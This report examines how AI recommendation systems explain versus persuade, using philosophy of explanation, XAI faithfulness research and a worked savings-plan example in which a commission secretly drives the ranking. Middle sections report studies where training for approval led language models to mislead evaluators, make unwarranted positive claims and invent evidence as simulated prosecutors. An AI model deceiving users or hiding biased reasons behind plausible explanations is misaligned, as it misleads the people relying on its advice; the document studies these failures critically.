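# Explanation and persuasion in AI systems that justify their recommendations

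## What explaining and persuading are, and how a recommendation mixes them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that recommends something, such as a film, a medical test or a savings account, often gives reasons for the recommendation. The reasons may describe how the system arrived at its output, defend the output as the right choice for the person reading it, or be meant to get that person to agree, by sound argument or by other means. Researchers disagree about whether a system should keep these three acts separate, and much of the disagreement depends on distinctions that predate computers.

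The problem goes back at least to expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, names William Swartout's XPLAIN of 1983 as one of the first systems to separate explaining from justifying. In XPLAIN, justifying a recommendation meant backing it with background knowledge. The review adds that a justification can also deceive, and gives the example of a notice that the country's best physicians supplied the input for a system. Such a notice may get people to adopt the system, but they learn nothing from it about the system's weaknesses.

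Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) calls "explanation" a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's label for a word that different people use to mean different things. In the paper's example, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car was saving a life, and a court wants to know who is liable for the damage to the wall. Each would call the answer they want an explanation and would find the other two answers useless.

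### Explanation and argument

Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, write that arguments and explanations both answer the question "why?" with reasons. But an argument tries to change someone's belief in a claim that is still uncertain, whereas people can explain something that everyone present already knows to be true.

In their example, someone walks into the kitchen and finds that a piece of cheese has been nibbled. The best hypothesis is that a mouse did it. The mouse explains the nibbled cheese, but it is not an argument that the cheese has been nibbled, because anyone can see that it has. The nibbled cheese is, however, a reason to believe there is a mouse.

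In ordinary talk, it can be hard to tell which fact is known and which is a guess. Mayes (2010), in *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning*, gives the example of the statement that a dog has a broken leg. A listener who doubts it asks how the speaker knows, and the right reply is evidence, such as that the dog won't put weight on the leg. A listener who accepts it asks how it happened, and the right reply is a cause, such as that a car hit the dog. But if the speaker says only "The dog has a broken leg. A car hit it," the wording doesn't show whether the speaker is explaining the broken leg or using it as evidence that a car hit the dog.

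The same sentence can therefore be an explanation to one person and an argument to another. "The bridge is unsafe because its supports have cracked" explains the danger to the engineer who closed the bridge, but it gives a driver who thinks the closure is needless an argument that the bridge is unsafe.

Philosophers disagree about whose state of mind determines whether something is an explanation or an argument. Mayes holds that it is the speaker's, so a person who takes the conclusion for granted and supplies a cause has given an explanation, even if the audience doubts the conclusion. Dufour (2017), in *Argument or Explanation*, rejects the idea that the speaker decides this, and points to people who neither accept nor doubt a claim because they have hardly thought about it. For advice from a machine, the audience's state of mind is the more useful test, because the concern is how the advice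 affects the people who read it. Most users who ask for a recommendation are like Dufour's undecided people, with no settled view of the answer.

Mayes also shows why such people are vulnerable. In one example, a writer claims that raising the minimum wage harms the poor because employers respond by firing some workers and making the rest work harder. The mechanism is easy to picture, so a reader without a view may be convinced. But the writer assumes the harm and explains its cause without giving evidence that it occurs, such as data linking wage rises to job losses. Mayes suggests calling this mistake the "Fallacy of the Convincing Explanation".

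Hahn and Tešić concede that explaining and persuading are sometimes hard to tell apart, and that a speaker sometimes does both at once. Govier, in *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, examines a passage that does both, from a 1971 report on cable television. The report said that the public could still shape the new medium, since governments had a history of regulating television and no massive vested interests had yet formed. Those facts are evidence that the public still had this power, and they are also the causes of it.

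Govier still distinguishes arguments from explanations, because a good argument and a good explanation have to pass different tests. If doctors are nearly always right about which children will catch measles, a doctor's prediction that Susan will catch it is strong evidence that she will, but it doesn't explain why she catches it, since predictions don't cause measles. Conversely, a dose of radiation that gives fewer than 5 per cent of people leukaemia can explain a patient's leukaemia afterwards, even though it would have been a poor reason to expect the disease.

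### Hempel's model

The best-known attempt to treat the two as one comes from the philosophy of science. Hempel and Oppenheim set out what became the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) gives the full version, in which an explanation consists of sentences C₁, …, Cₖ about particular facts and sentences L₁, …, Lᵣ that state general laws. Together these entail the sentence E, which describes what is to be explained, and at least one law must be necessary to the deduction.

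Hempel illustrates the model with something John Dewey noticed while washing up. When Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles swelled from under the rims and then shrank back. The particular facts are that the glasses were hot, that they trapped cool air and that a film of soapy water sealed them. The laws are those of gases and heat exchange. Given these facts and laws, the bubbles were to be expected. An explanation therefore has the form of an argument whose conclusion is already known.

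Critics have produced arguments that fit the model but explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard example. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction explains the shadow. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Wesley Salmon, whose work the encyclopedia describes, concluded that explanations are not arguments, partly because an irrelevant premise does an argument no harm but ruins an explanation. Van Fraassen (1980) also denied that explanations are arguments, and defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question.

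Part of Hempel's discussion survives the objections and bears directly on recommendations. Hempel separates why-questions that seek an explanation from why-questions that seek reasons for belief. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses presupposes that they do, while someone who asks "why?" when told that a hurricane will veer out to sea wants grounds for believing the forecast. Hempel also holds that any adequate answer to "why is it the case that *p*?" is a potential answer to "what grounds are there for believing that *p*?" Both of these questions are about the same *p*, whereas a recommendation involves two propositions.

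### The two questions behind a recommendation

Suppose an assistant recommends option X. The user can see on the screen that it did so, and if she is curious, she can ask for an explanation of why. The claim that X is right for her is a separate matter. She may well doubt it, and anyone who wants her to believe it should give her an argument for it.

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018), the computer scientists Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown used "explanation" for answers to "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and "justification" for answers to "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" Miller (2017) draws a similar distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, citing a paper by Biran and Cotton. In this version, a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. In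 the rest of this report, an *account of the system* states what made the system produce a recommendation, and a *case for the recommendation* states why the recommended option is the right one for the user.

By Hempel's rule, a good account of the system gives grounds for believing only that the system would recommend X. To conclude that X is right for her, the user also needs the premise that this system, working in this way, tends to recommend the right thing. Sometimes she has it. A commuter whose route planner has found the quickest road on fifty mornings has decent grounds to trust it on the fifty-first, and learning that the planner uses live traffic data adds to those grounds. Hahn and Tešić stress that how much an argument should change a belief depends partly on the reliability of its source, and they report experiments of their own in which the reliability of the person explaining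 changed the impact of an explanation. So a user who knows nothing about the system's record makes a mistake if she goes from "this is how it works" to "so I should follow it", but a user with evidence like the commuter's may not.

People seem to take the step without checking for the missing premise. Hahn and Tešić collect findings that an explanation raises people's confidence in the claim explained, even when the claim is about a future event or a past one that may never have happened. They also cite findings that people use explanations to support a claim when evidence for it is scarce. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found in 1978 that an empty reason can satisfy people if it is phrased as a reason.

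The person or firm that supplies an explanation may benefit when people confuse explaining with persuading. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that an explainer may want to build trust while the recipient wants to understand, and that an explainer can nudge people into not contesting an unjustifiable decision by giving it a rational-looking basis.

### What makes it persuasion

Persuasion is broader than argument, and definitions of it differ in whether they refer to a message's effect or to the intention behind it. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for measuring persuasive language, follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and defines persuasion as a message changing an audience's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of how language models persuade in everyday conversation, defines it as communication meant to shift beliefs, opinions or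 attitudes.

Persuasion here means any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, with or without good reasons. The attempt has to be deliberate because, if the effect were enough, a dry and accurate account of a ranking program would count as persuasion whenever it changed a reader's mind, and explaining and persuading would be indistinguishable even in principle. When software does the communicating, the intent is usually that of the people who built or instructed it. The definition is harder to apply to persuasive wording that language models may produce without being asked, which *Spontaneous Persuasion* audits.

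Rational persuasion works by reasons and evidence that the hearer can inspect and reject. *Persuasion Index* compares two messages against plastic pollution that reach the same conclusion, one using statistics and references to institutions, the other using urgency and threat. A reader can look up a statistic and find that it is wrong, but can't look up a feeling of urgency, even if the urgency is warranted. Emotional appeal alone doesn't amount to manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens the hearer's capacity to reason. Scholars and lawmakers define manipulation in several competing ways.

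### Savings plan A or savings plan B

In an invented example, a saver with €10,000 tells an assistant that she will want the money in three years for a deposit on a flat. Plan A pays 4 per cent a year, but she loses all the interest if she withdraws the money before the three years are up. Plan B pays 3.2 per cent a year and allows withdrawals at any time. The assistant recommends plan A. The recommendation comes from a program that gives each plan points for its interest rate, for access to the money and for any commission the provider pays to the assistant's owner.

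| | Interest | Access | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Plan B | 32 | 20 | 0 | 52 |

An account of the system would read like this:

> Our program scored both plans on interest, access and commission. Plan A got 55 points and plan B got 52. Five of plan A's points come from a commission that its provider pays us. Without them, plan B would have come first.

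A case for the recommendation would read differently:

> You want the money in three years. Over that time plan A earns you about €1,249 and plan B about €991. But plan A pays nothing if you withdraw early, so plan B is the better choice if there is a fair chance you will need the money sooner.

And here is a sales pitch for the same advice:

> Savers like you love plan A! Rates like this don't stay around, and people who wait always wish they hadn't. Lock in your future today.

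The saver can use the program's account of its ranking to judge the program. She can see whether it weighed what she cares about, see that it also weighed the commission, and decide how far to trust its next recommendation. She cannot tell from the account whether plan A suits her. The commission put plan A first, which is alarming, but a biased process can still pick the right plan. If she is certain not to touch the money, plan A earns her about €258 more, however the program scored it.

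The case lets her judge the plan, because she can check the sums and compare them with her own circumstances, about which the program has only partial information. If she thinks there is more than about a one in five chance that she will have to withdraw shortly before the three years are up, plan B has the higher expected interest. But the case leaves out the commission. Although every sentence in it is true, a saver who took it as an explanation of the system would form a false belief about why the assistant chose plan A.

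The pitch gives her little to judge the advice by. It contains no interest rate and no condition to compare with her plans, and "savers like you" is too vague to check. The advice may still be good, but pitches are hard to assess because the same three sentences would work equally well for a plan that was wrong for her.

Real interfaces tend to show shorter text than any of these. "We recommend plan A because it pays 4 per cent" is part of the account, since plan A got most of its points from its rate. It is also part of the case, and would work as a marketing pitch. The saver can't tell from the word "because" whether she is reading the account or the case.

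### Terms for judging explanations and the people who use them

*Faithfulness* is how closely a stated explanation matches what produced the output. A faithful explanation does not guarantee good advice. Gilpin and colleagues describe an image model for cancer diagnosis whose explanation highlighted the hospital's name on the scan. That explanation accurately reflected a faulty model. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If the assistant presented the case for plan A as the reason for its ranking, that explanation would be highly plausible but unfaithful, because it omits the commission.

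The gap matters most for language models, which write their reasons as free text. According to *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), researchers often see such text as written to be plausible, and some doubt that it shows what the model actually did.

An explanation's *persuasiveness* is how much it raises the chance that the user accepts the recommendation. Its *effectiveness* is how well it helps her judge whether the recommended option suits her. The pitch might be very persuasive but almost completely ineffective. The case for plan A is quite effective even if it leads her to choose plan B.

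The remaining terms describe how people behave over many decisions. *Reliance* is how often they follow the system's advice, and *overreliance* is following it when it is wrong. *Discernment* is the gap between how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

A made-up example shows why all three are needed. Suppose savers choosing between two plans follow the assistant 80 times in 100 when it is right and 60 times in 100 when it is wrong, so discernment is 20 points. The owner then rewrites every explanation as a pitch, and both figures rise by ten points. Overreliance has grown, but discernment is unchanged. If the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, the share of savers who end up with the right plan still rises from 72 to 78 per cent, because there is more good advice to follow than bad. If it is right only half the time, the share stays at 60 per cent.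 Persuasion that does not improve discernment can therefore leave people better off, but only while the system is right more often than wrong, and they are no better able than before to notice when that changes.

There are three positions on what designers should do. The first is that they should keep explaining the system separate from trying to persuade the user. This view goes back to Herman (2017), whose *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* distinguishes descriptive explanations, which aim at fidelity to the model, from persuasive ones, which suit human preferences. The second is that explanations of machine advice persuade in any case, so designers should combine explanation and persuasion openly and do it well. The third is that every recommendation is an argument that the user must be able to contest. This position can draw on Mittelstadt and colleagues'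 demand that explanations should let people debate whether a decision is justified.

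## The case for keeping explanation and persuasion apart

Researchers often explain a complicated machine-learning model by building a simpler model, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree, that imitates it. Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations is about these imitations.

Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it has the highest fidelity that its format allows. The builder chooses a format, such as decision trees up to a certain size, and looks for the tree whose predictions are closest to the model's. A persuasive explanation has lower fidelity than its format allows because the builder also tried to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought. In Herman's view, descriptive explanations serve transparency and persuasive ones serve user trust, and these two aims can conflict.

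The conflict matters most when researchers judge explanations by asking people, because people understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. Suppose a lending model rejects applicants mostly because of their postcode, but the loan officers testing its explanations assume it relies on income. An explanation that mentions income will seem sensible to them and score higher than one that mentions postcode. Herman expects publication to make this bias worse, since the highest-scoring methods get published and other researchers copy them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well.

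### Describing first and adapting second

Herman proposes splitting the work into two steps. The builder first produces the most faithful explanation possible in the chosen format, without trying to keep it simple, and then adapts it to its readers. In Herman's example, the first step yields a decision tree of depth 40, in which a case may pass through 40 yes-or-no questions before it reaches an answer. Few people could follow that, so in the second step the builder deletes everything below depth 10.

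She could have grown a ten-level tree from the start, but having the full tree too lets her run both on the same cases, count where they differ, and tell users what the cut changed. If the full tree agrees with the model in 97 cases out of 100 and the short one in 88 (invented figures), users of the short tree should know about the extra mismatches, especially if most of them involve, say, self-employed applicants. Herman puts more weight on the practical benefit that researchers can check the first step by computer and keep expensive user studies for the second.

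Herman also sketches another remedy, which is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation has to minimise. The added term is

C_user × Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the outcome the user expects in case i, ŷ_expl(xᵢ) is the outcome the explanation predicts, and C_user is a number from 0 to 1 for how firmly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 80 per cent and the user puts it at 40 per cent. If the builder adds this term to the squared gap between explanation and model, then at C_user = 1 the best-scoring explanation shows a risk of 60 per cent, which is neither the model's estimate nor the user's. At C_user = 0 it shows 80 per cent. The method can move the explanation away from the model's estimate, but anyone who reads the formula can see how far. Herman admits that the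 method misses any user trait the builder did not think to include.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) repeats the warning that testing explanations on people can reward persuasive systems over transparent ones. The paper rates an explanation on interpretability, meaning whether people can understand it, and on completeness, meaning how accurately it describes the system and in how many situations it lets people anticipate what the system will do. It is hard for an explanation to score well on both. A printout of every parameter and operation in ResNet, a well-known image classifier, would be perfectly complete but too long for people to understand, because ResNet has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to label one picture.

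Herman asked when it is unethical to alter an explanation to persuade, but left the question open. Gilpin and colleagues answer that it is wrong to simplify a description to raise trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification, and worse to tune it to hide the system's undesirable features. They want researchers to judge a method over its whole range, from the most readable version to the most complete. By that standard, showing only ten levels of a tree is acceptable if the reader can also open the levels below. Their survey lists gaining users' trust among the purposes of explainable models, so they object to winning trust by concealment, not to seeking it.

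Other researchers continued to treat persuasiveness as a merit. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists "persuasibility" among the qualities to measure, with user satisfaction and user trust as possible measures. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney had argued long before, in research on recommender systems, that an explanation should not "sell" the item.

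### What being convinced is worth

The main argument for separation is about what users can learn from an explanation. A user who cannot check a piece of advice herself can still learn something about it from whether the explanation convinces her, as long as explanations of good advice convince her more often than explanations of bad advice.

Suppose an assistant's advice is right 70 per cent of the time, and its explanations convince a user 90 per cent of the time when the advice is right and 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Out of 100 recommendations, she is convinced by 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones. So when she is convinced, she can be 63/72, or 87.5 per cent, confident that the advice is right. Now suppose the assistant's owner rewrites the explanations, and wrong advice convinces her 85 per cent of the time.

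| | Wrong advice convinces 30% of the time | Wrong advice convinces 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the advice is right if she is convinced | 87.5% | 71% |
| Chance the advice is right if she is not convinced | 25% | 61% |
| Right choices per 100 if she follows only advice that convinces her | 84 | 67.5 |

After the rewrite, she learns almost nothing from being convinced by an explanation, since she could have been 70 per cent confident without reading it. She also learns far less than before from being unconvinced. The last row assumes that there are two options and that she takes the other one whenever she is unconvinced. With the rewritten explanations, she would make more right choices by ignoring them and accepting every recommendation, which would give her 70 in 100.

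The odds that the advice is right start at 7 to 3. By Bayes' rule, being convinced multiplies those odds by the ratio of the rate at which explanations convince people when the advice is right to the rate when it is wrong. A ratio of 90 to 30 raises the odds to 7 to 1, while a ratio of 90 to 85 barely changes them. If every explanation convinced everyone, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay the same.

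Training for acceptance tends to raise the acceptance rates for both right and wrong recommendations, and the rate for wrong ones has more room to rise. Before the rewrite, the user rejected 28 of 100 recommendations, of which 7 were right and 21 were wrong. An owner who earns the same from every acceptance gains as much when the user accepts one of the 21 as when she accepts one of the 7. These figures do not show how the extra acceptances will be split between right and wrong advice. If a system is right more often than wrong, an equal rise in both rates still leaves people with more right choices, so the harm depends on how much of the extra acceptance goes to wrong advice.

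Hahn and Tešić define a good explanation as one that should convince a rational person, regardless of what actually convinces people, because the aim is for users to trust a system as much as its quality warrants. They recommend the Bayesian framework as a common standard for judging explanations. Without one, they suspect, user studies will only accumulate findings about how much each system convinced people. Users can't easily tell by introspection whether an explanation should convince them. Psychologists have shown that people often find their own explanations of how everyday things work more convincing than they deserve, a result known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

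### Does training for acceptance make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers before and after a model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rate highly, usually with a "reward model" that imitates the ratings. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, together with its argument for the answer. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. On programming problems it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The models hardly became more accurate. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, acceptance of wrong answers rose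 far less.

These figures deserve much less weight than they appear to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not reward a correct answer over a plausible one. They then re-ran one of the three experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the misleading pattern (reward up, accuracy down) disappeared. The pattern was also absent from a control run with the newer model and the shortened passages, so the missing text cannot be the whole cause. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives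 to mislead.

The exchange suggests that training a system to have its answers accepted does the least damage when whoever gives the reward can check those answers, because giving correct answers is then a good way to get them accepted. But people who ask a machine for a recommendation often cannot check it.

Other experiments have found similar effects, though they measure what models write rather than what people believe. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared two small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. The share of responses making a positive claim rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent where it was negative. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues had models act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. They gave the models a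 fixed list of evidence and rewarded them for raising a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a stubborn juror, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. Appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over inventions. The juror was another language model, so the numbers may not apply to human jurors.

Replacing human testers with AI judges would not remove the problem, since *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that they can be misled too. Changing what explanations are rewarded for is more promising. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains a simulator on a large record of human decisions to predict what people will decide after reading a text and an explanation of it. It then rewards explanations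 that make the correct decision more likely. In the savings example, this would reward an explanation that dissuaded the saver from choosing plan A when plan A was wrong for her. Supporters of separation can welcome that, but such an explanation still need not describe what the system did.

### Autonomy and accountability

Unlike the earlier arguments, the argument from autonomy would still hold if a system were nearly always right. When the saver asks how the assistant arrived at plan A, she wants to understand its reasoning. Suppose the assistant argues for plan A instead, because its owner chose that kind of reply to raise sales. The owner has then used her question to influence her decision, though she did not ask to be persuaded.

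Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone good reasons can wrong her. It may be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to find or weigh those reasons herself, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) adds a worry about scale, because AI systems can change people's views on almost anything. When they do so by rhetoric, people tend to lose ownership of the views they end up with.

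Still, someone who asks for a recommendation has invited some influence, and few people feel insulted when an adviser they consulted defends the advice. Tsai's conditions fit unrequested persuasion better than requested advice. So under the autonomy argument, a system may argue for its recommendation, but its owner must answer the question the user asked and not pass off an answer to a different question as the answer to that one.

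A separate account of the system also helps with accountability. If plan A turns out badly and the saver complains, an ombudsman will want to know that a commission decided the ranking. Given only the case for plan A, the ombudsman would look instead at whether the plan was a reasonable product. Gilpin and colleagues write in their 2022 paper on the ambiguity of "explanation" that auditors and regulators need a trail of the human and algorithmic decisions behind an outcome. They also describe a "dark pattern" (a design that tricks its users) in which a system becomes trusted without being trustworthy.

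Explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends them to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces misleading explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents, who keep the people they act for informed and check with them when their authority is unclear. Explanations could let an AI agent do the same, but the paper warns that users may feel a false comfort merely because the agent has explained itself. Accountability strictly requires only that someone keep a faithful record and let investigators see it, not that every user read it.

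### The objection that every explanation simplifies

No explanation includes everything, so whoever gives one has to choose what to include with a listener in mind. Herman defines user understanding as a persuasive goal, along with trust, because both depend on how people think. This definition makes explanation and persuasion harder to separate, because if trying to be understood is already persuasion, hardly any explanation that people can use will qualify as descriptive.

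The best reply is to correct Herman on this point, since researchers can test understanding against the model but cannot test trust that way, because trust can rise whatever the model does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation improves her predictions, she has learned something about the model.

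Even an honest explainer has to decide what can be left out. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, compares simplified explanations of AI with the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when such misrepresentation helps. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but this is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions barely affect how the gas behaves. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, but treated nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

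One test Sullivan considers requires the model's decision to stay the same when any combination of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant is removed. Formally, b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I, where b is the decision, X is the full set of inputs, and I is the set of supposedly irrelevant inputs.

The test works well on the savings assistant. "We recommend plan A because it pays 4 per cent" fails because it leaves out access and commission. Plan A still leads by 40 points to 32 with both removed, but plan B wins by 52 to 50 when only the commission is removed. "Plan A came first because of its interest rate and a commission from its provider" passes because it leaves out only access, and plan A still leads by 45 to 32 without it. This second sentence is an honest short account of how the system ranked the plans, but it doesn't make a case for choosing plan A.

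Sullivan adds that when explanations reach the public, users need to be told that they are idealisations, because most users of an AI system don't know where its explanation stops working, as physicists do with the gas law. Current tools have trouble even with the earlier steps. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best explanation method approached only 85 per cent agreement with the model it explained, and an experiment in which researchers made two popular methods hide the feature that mattered most.

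### The objection that laypeople cannot use a faithful account

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, compared written narratives with a display that highlighted parts of the review. Participants found the narratives coherent and human-like, and the highlighting opaque and seemingly arbitrary. The paper describes a dilemma between explanations that are true to the model but unusable, and friendly stories only weakly tied to what the model did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) even defines a good AI explanation by its fit with the recipient's mental model, the property Herman feared testers would reward.

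Adding detail to explanations does not solve the problem. According to research that *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites, people given a complex explanation may ignore it, or may rely on the system more simply because there is an explanation. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue from a user study that this habit leaves people open to deception by output that follows best practice in explainable AI.

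Defenders of separation can grant all of this, since adapting the explanation to its readers is the second of Herman's two steps. An explainer may shorten, translate and pick examples for a layperson, but she may not choose the content according to whether the layperson will agree. The account of the savings program, for example, used four sentences and no technical vocabulary, although it was bad for sales.

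Some users need reassurance. Gilpin and colleagues say that a patient needs a medical system to build confidence, among other things, particularly in an emergency, when there is no time to study how the system works. Someone who favors keeping explanation and persuasion apart would reassure the patient with the case for the treatment and the system's record of successes and failures, without presenting either as the system's reasoning.

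The objection is strongest for large neural networks. The savings program adds up three scores, so it can be explained briefly and faithfully. A model with billions of parameters may have no explanation that is both short enough to read and good enough to pass Sullivan's test. The provider would then have to admit that nobody can say exactly why the system made the recommendation, and let people judge the case for the recommendation on its merits.

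## The case for combining them

People can understand how an AI system works and still see no reason to use it. Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, describe a sales-prediction tool that was 90 per cent accurate but had only 10 per cent adoption. Experienced sellers disregarded it because it clashed with their professional intuition, while inexperienced ones trusted it too much. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations should cover both how a system works and why it merits use, because AI is only one of many possible solutions to a user's problem.

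A reason to use a system is different from a reason to follow a particular recommendation. The saver might be right to consult the assistant, because it has information on more plans than she does, and also right to turn down plan A. But both kinds of reason are arguments, and Liu and colleagues see no reason to exclude arguments from explanations. They regard an explanation as a designed artefact, because somebody chooses its format and wording. Those choices affect what users do even if the designer gave them no thought.

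### Logic, credibility and emotion

The framework uses Aristotle's three means of persuasion: *logos*, the reasoning in a message; *ethos*, the credibility of its source; and *pathos*, the feelings it arouses. Liu and colleagues sort features of existing interfaces under these headings.

GamCoach, an example of logos, tells loan applicants what changes to their finances would improve their chances of approval. On a seven-point scale, users gave it 5.61 for helping them find ways to improve their applications but 4.90 for ease of understanding. Nobody tested whether chance could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues still take the difference as a sign that people can use a system well without understanding it deeply.

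For ethos, they cite a sales tool that showed how colleagues had responded to the AI's recommendations, and why. Users said this made them trust the tool more. A seller can weigh a colleague's reasons as evidence, but some signs of credibility are much less informative. In another experiment, people rated an AI agent as more intelligent when it explained itself with numbers, even if they did not understand the numbers.

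Pathos covers emojis, colour and tone of voice. One study in the review found that robotic phrasing made people more anxious and made the AI seem less useful. Emotional appeals can also make people more cautious. For example, a warning that the AI may be wrong slows users down and gets them to read the explanation more critically. Another study found that after an AI failed, people who saw explanations were less likely to accept its next piece of advice than people who saw none.

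The review shows that designers already use these techniques, but it is weaker evidence that users benefit. Liu and colleagues selected the studies and used their own judgement to decide which appeal each result belonged to, as they acknowledge. One of their examples also shows how a friendlier tone can leave out essential information. In the plain version, a system recommends a lower dose of insulin because the patient plans to drink more than one unit of alcohol. The rewritten version, in the voice of a supportive nurse, suggests "a small adjustment" to the dose to keep the patient feeling well, but doesn't say that the dose should be lower. Alcohol can itself cause low blood sugar, so a patient who raised the dose could be in danger.

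### What explaining and persuading can borrow from each other

The computer scientist Anthony Hunter works on chatbots that try to change people's minds by exchanging arguments with them. In his 2021 talk *Computational Persuasion and Explainable AI*, he uses three sentences about vaccines to show how explaining and persuading overlap. "The vaccine is kept very cold because it is biologically unstable" only explains, "Take the vaccine, everyone else is" only persuades, and "Take the vaccine, it will greatly lower your risk of serious illness" does both.

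Hunter concludes that "non-manipulative persuasion is founded on good explanations". The third sentence gives the listener a fact about what the vaccine does, which she can look up and compare with her own risk, while the second only tells her what other people are doing.

Hunter also thinks that people who explain should borrow techniques from persuasion. They should keep a model of the listener, choose the explanations most likely to resonate with her, leave out the rest and find the most effective wording. Much of this is ordinary good teaching, and Herman would allow it as a second step, after a faithful description.

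But a model of what the listener cares about can also lead the system to answer a different point from the one she raised. In Hunter's example, a user objects that building cycle lanes is too expensive for the city. The chatbot can reply that cycle lanes help the local economy and bring the city more tax, or that cycling is cheaper for citizens than driving or public transport. Because this user cares most about her own finances and least about the city's, the chatbot picks the second reply, which may be persuasive but doesn't answer her objection.

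Hunter's group tested a chatbot that tailors its arguments on 100 people, using 51 arguments about cycling to work. The tailored version and a baseline version each moved 6 per cent of people from a negative view to a positive one. The baseline also moved 4 per cent from positive to negative, while the tailored version moved none in that direction. Hunter reports the improvement as statistically significant, but it comes from only a few people, and tailoring seems to have prevented some negative shifts without persuading more people.

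*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* also says that whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it and why. It lists five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. Context matters too. Liu and colleagues compare two studies of explanations that pointed to similar past cases. People found these explanations less fair than other kinds in criminal justice, but in tasks such as predicting incomes, the explanations helped them judge when to rely on the AI.

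This does not make every purpose legitimate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* also warns that one output can have several correct explanations, which lets a provider pick the most convenient one. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application and tells her that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both explanations are correct, but the bank chose the one that served its own purpose rather than hers.

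### Is a neutral explanation possible?

Defenders of combining explanation and persuasion can also appeal to psychology. Hahn and Tešić report that explanations raise people's confidence, and this happens even when nobody is trying to persuade. People who merely explain how a future event might come about grow more confident that it will, although they have received no new evidence. One study that Hahn and Tešić cite, by Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross (1980), concerns how explanations help beliefs survive after the information behind them has been discredited.

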